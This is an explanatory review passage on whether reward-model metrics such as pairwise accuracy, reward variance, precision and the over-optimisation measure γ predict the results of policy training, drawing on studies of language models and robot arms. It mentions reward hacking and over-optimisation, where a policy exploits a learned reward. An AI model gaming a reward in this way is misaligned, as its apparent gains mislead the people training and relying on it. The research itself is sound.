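A reward can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, meaning that the learned scores differ little across the answers a policy gives to a prompt. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, training pushes the policy strongly towards the better one. If their rewards are 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking is the same but the push is 100 times weaker.

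Multiplying every score by 100 would fix that example, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance is then a problem when most of a reward's range goes to answers that the policy hardly ever gives. They prove that the time needed for a given gain in any reward, learned or true, is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward only has to give one good answer a much higher score than every other answer.

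The experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. Five learned rewards were each fitted to a different mixture of the base policy's own answers and answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A sixth reward kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed the scores together.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the base policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
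|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the base policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse. A less accurate reward can therefore give better results than a more accurate one early in training but worse results later.

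After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the base policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of rewards and Razin and colleagues had designed one of them to be both accurate and slow. The disagreement between the two accuracy measures is more worrying for ordinary practice. Among the five learned rewards, the one with the highest accuracy on the dataset had the lowest on the base policy's own answers, and Razin and colleagues found that rewards of this kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

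High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several base policies, the model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in learned reward, but this didn't carry over to true reward. The best reward model also differed between base policies, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice.

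### Robot rewards that ranked well

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) give evidence that better scores go with better policies. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded attempts, without running the new policy to collect more. Their learned rewards used camera images to classify whether a simulated arm had completed its task at each moment. They tested these classifications on 59 to 101 labelled attempts per task.

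Accuracy did not help predict success after training, because most moments show an unfinished task. If 2% of moments show success, a reward that never detects success is 98% accurate. Precision, the share of moments marked as successes that really were, correlated with the final policy's return, and so did two measures that combine precision with the share of successes found. These correlations were not strong enough to identify the best reward in advance. Rewards with very high scores on these measures reliably trained good policies, but some with low scores did too.

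The training algorithm was part of the reason. It imitated recorded actions and used the learned reward only to decide which ones to imitate more, so the policy had little opportunity to drift into behaviour for which the reward was wrong. D4PG, an algorithm that doesn't imitate in this way, reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks with the true reward but failed completely when Konyushkova and colleagues gave it a learned reward. A test of the reward alone could not have predicted this failure, since the reward was the same for both algorithms.

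Mattson and colleagues, however, found that a better-ranking reward can train a worse policy. This also held for a classifier that recognised finished tasks, which put 76% of held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 71% for the reward built from quality grades, but trained a much worse policy. The frame-sequence reward, which had failed in the same way, rose at the end of failed attempts too, probably because it had learned to treat the last frame of any video as the goal.

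The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The two rewards that ordered the most pairs correctly in Mattson and colleagues' test (84% and 85%) both trained good policies. As in the offline study, a very high score was a good sign, but among middling scores, a reward with a higher score could train a worse policy. Lee and colleagues' correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and performance came from versions of a single model, whereas Mattson and colleagues compared different methods.

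### Benchmarks for language-model rewards

Wen and colleagues tested the link between reward-model accuracy and results in language models. They fitted ten reward models to the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain from training on the learned reward as a fraction of the gain from training on the true one. The correlation between this fraction and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. Rewards with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

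If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards, accuracy on random pairs is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. A share ρ² of any rise in the learned score is then real, which is 35% of the rise at an accuracy of 70% and 90% of it at an accuracy of 90%. Some of the measured results fell well outside this relationship. With one model as the true reward, optimisation caused almost no decline, while with another, nearly every learned reward led to a decline. The errors must therefore have had some structure that accuracy doesn't measure.

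The best test pairs depended on how hard the policy would be optimised. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, but for PPO it was more informative to compare very good answers with middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy further towards the top of the range. Wolf and colleagues similarly point out that comparing the average learned and gold scores misses differences among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. They instead compare the whole distributions of the two scores, although two rewards can have matching distributions and still favour different answers.

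*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-optimisation directly. It uses 14 public reward models to select among up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, and plots the learned score and the true result against distance from the base policy. Its measure, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. γ is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if the learned curve is twice as high throughout.

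This measure accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the results of PPO training. It also predicted best-of-n results on the same problems, but this is less impressive because γ comes from best-of-n on those problems. Measuring it takes over 500,000 generated solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would give nearly the same answer. They compared 16 designs:

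| Test design | Share of variation in γ explained |
|---|---|
| One human-written solution against one wrong solution from GPT-4 | 3% |
| One rewritten solution against one wrong solution from a random model | 82% |
| Three correct solutions against three wrong ones, all from random models | 94% |

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the first design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens, far fewer than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model can score well by recognising the difference in style. This shortcut is less useful when there are several solutions from different models. The rewritten solutions are human ones that GPT-4o expanded into full steps.

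Kim and colleagues advise against choosing whichever test tracks γ most closely. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained 83% of the PPO variation. The advice is sensible, but with 14 reward models this difference could easily be chance.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) supports the distinction between selection and training. Its scores strongly predicted best-of-n results across 113 reward models, but reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

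Most of these studies use a gold model or an answer key as the true reward, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained a separate chat model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the results, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. They then used cheaper tests to predict how well the trained models would do. Each reward model only picked answers from a fixed set that the base model had written, so the experiment is closer to best-of-n than to a long training run.

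### Measurements matched to outcomes

The studies disagree less once each measurement is matched to the rollouts behind it and the outcome it was meant to predict.

| Measurement | Rollouts | What it predicted | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs (Wen and colleagues) | Benchmark answers from several models | Share of the possible gain (correlation 0.75 for best-of-n, 0.64 for PPO) | Large differences between equally accurate rewards |
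| Accuracy on pairs (Mattson and colleagues) | 400 held-out attempts of mixed quality | Good policies from the two best-ranking rewards | Order of the middling rewards |
| Precision and related scores (Konyushkova and colleagues) | Labelled recorded attempts | Good policies, when the scores were very high | Failure under another algorithm |
| Correlation between rewards (Pan and colleagues) | 30 from one policy | The safest and worst cases | Exploitation despite positive correlation |
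| Reward variance (Razin and colleagues) | The base policy's answers | Early gain in true reward (correlation 0.83) | Later decline |
| γ (Kim and colleagues) | Up to 1,024 answers per problem, selected by the reward | More than 70% of the variation in PPO results | Tested only on mathematics |
| Average score per outcome (Luo and colleagues) | The base policy's labelled attempts | Whether wrong-object failures would increase, in nine of nine studies | Failures that nobody had labelled |

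The Franka experiment's correlations of 0.38 and 0.59 don't belong in any of these rows, because they were measured within videos.

For a short training run, the base policy's own rollouts are the most useful to label, because they show how much the reward's scores differ between rollouts and which failures it scores highly. Rollouts that are rare at the start matter increasingly as the run gets longer. Best-of-n sampling can produce some of these before training begins, and labelling the highest-scoring ones tests the reward on the rollouts that matter most in a long run.
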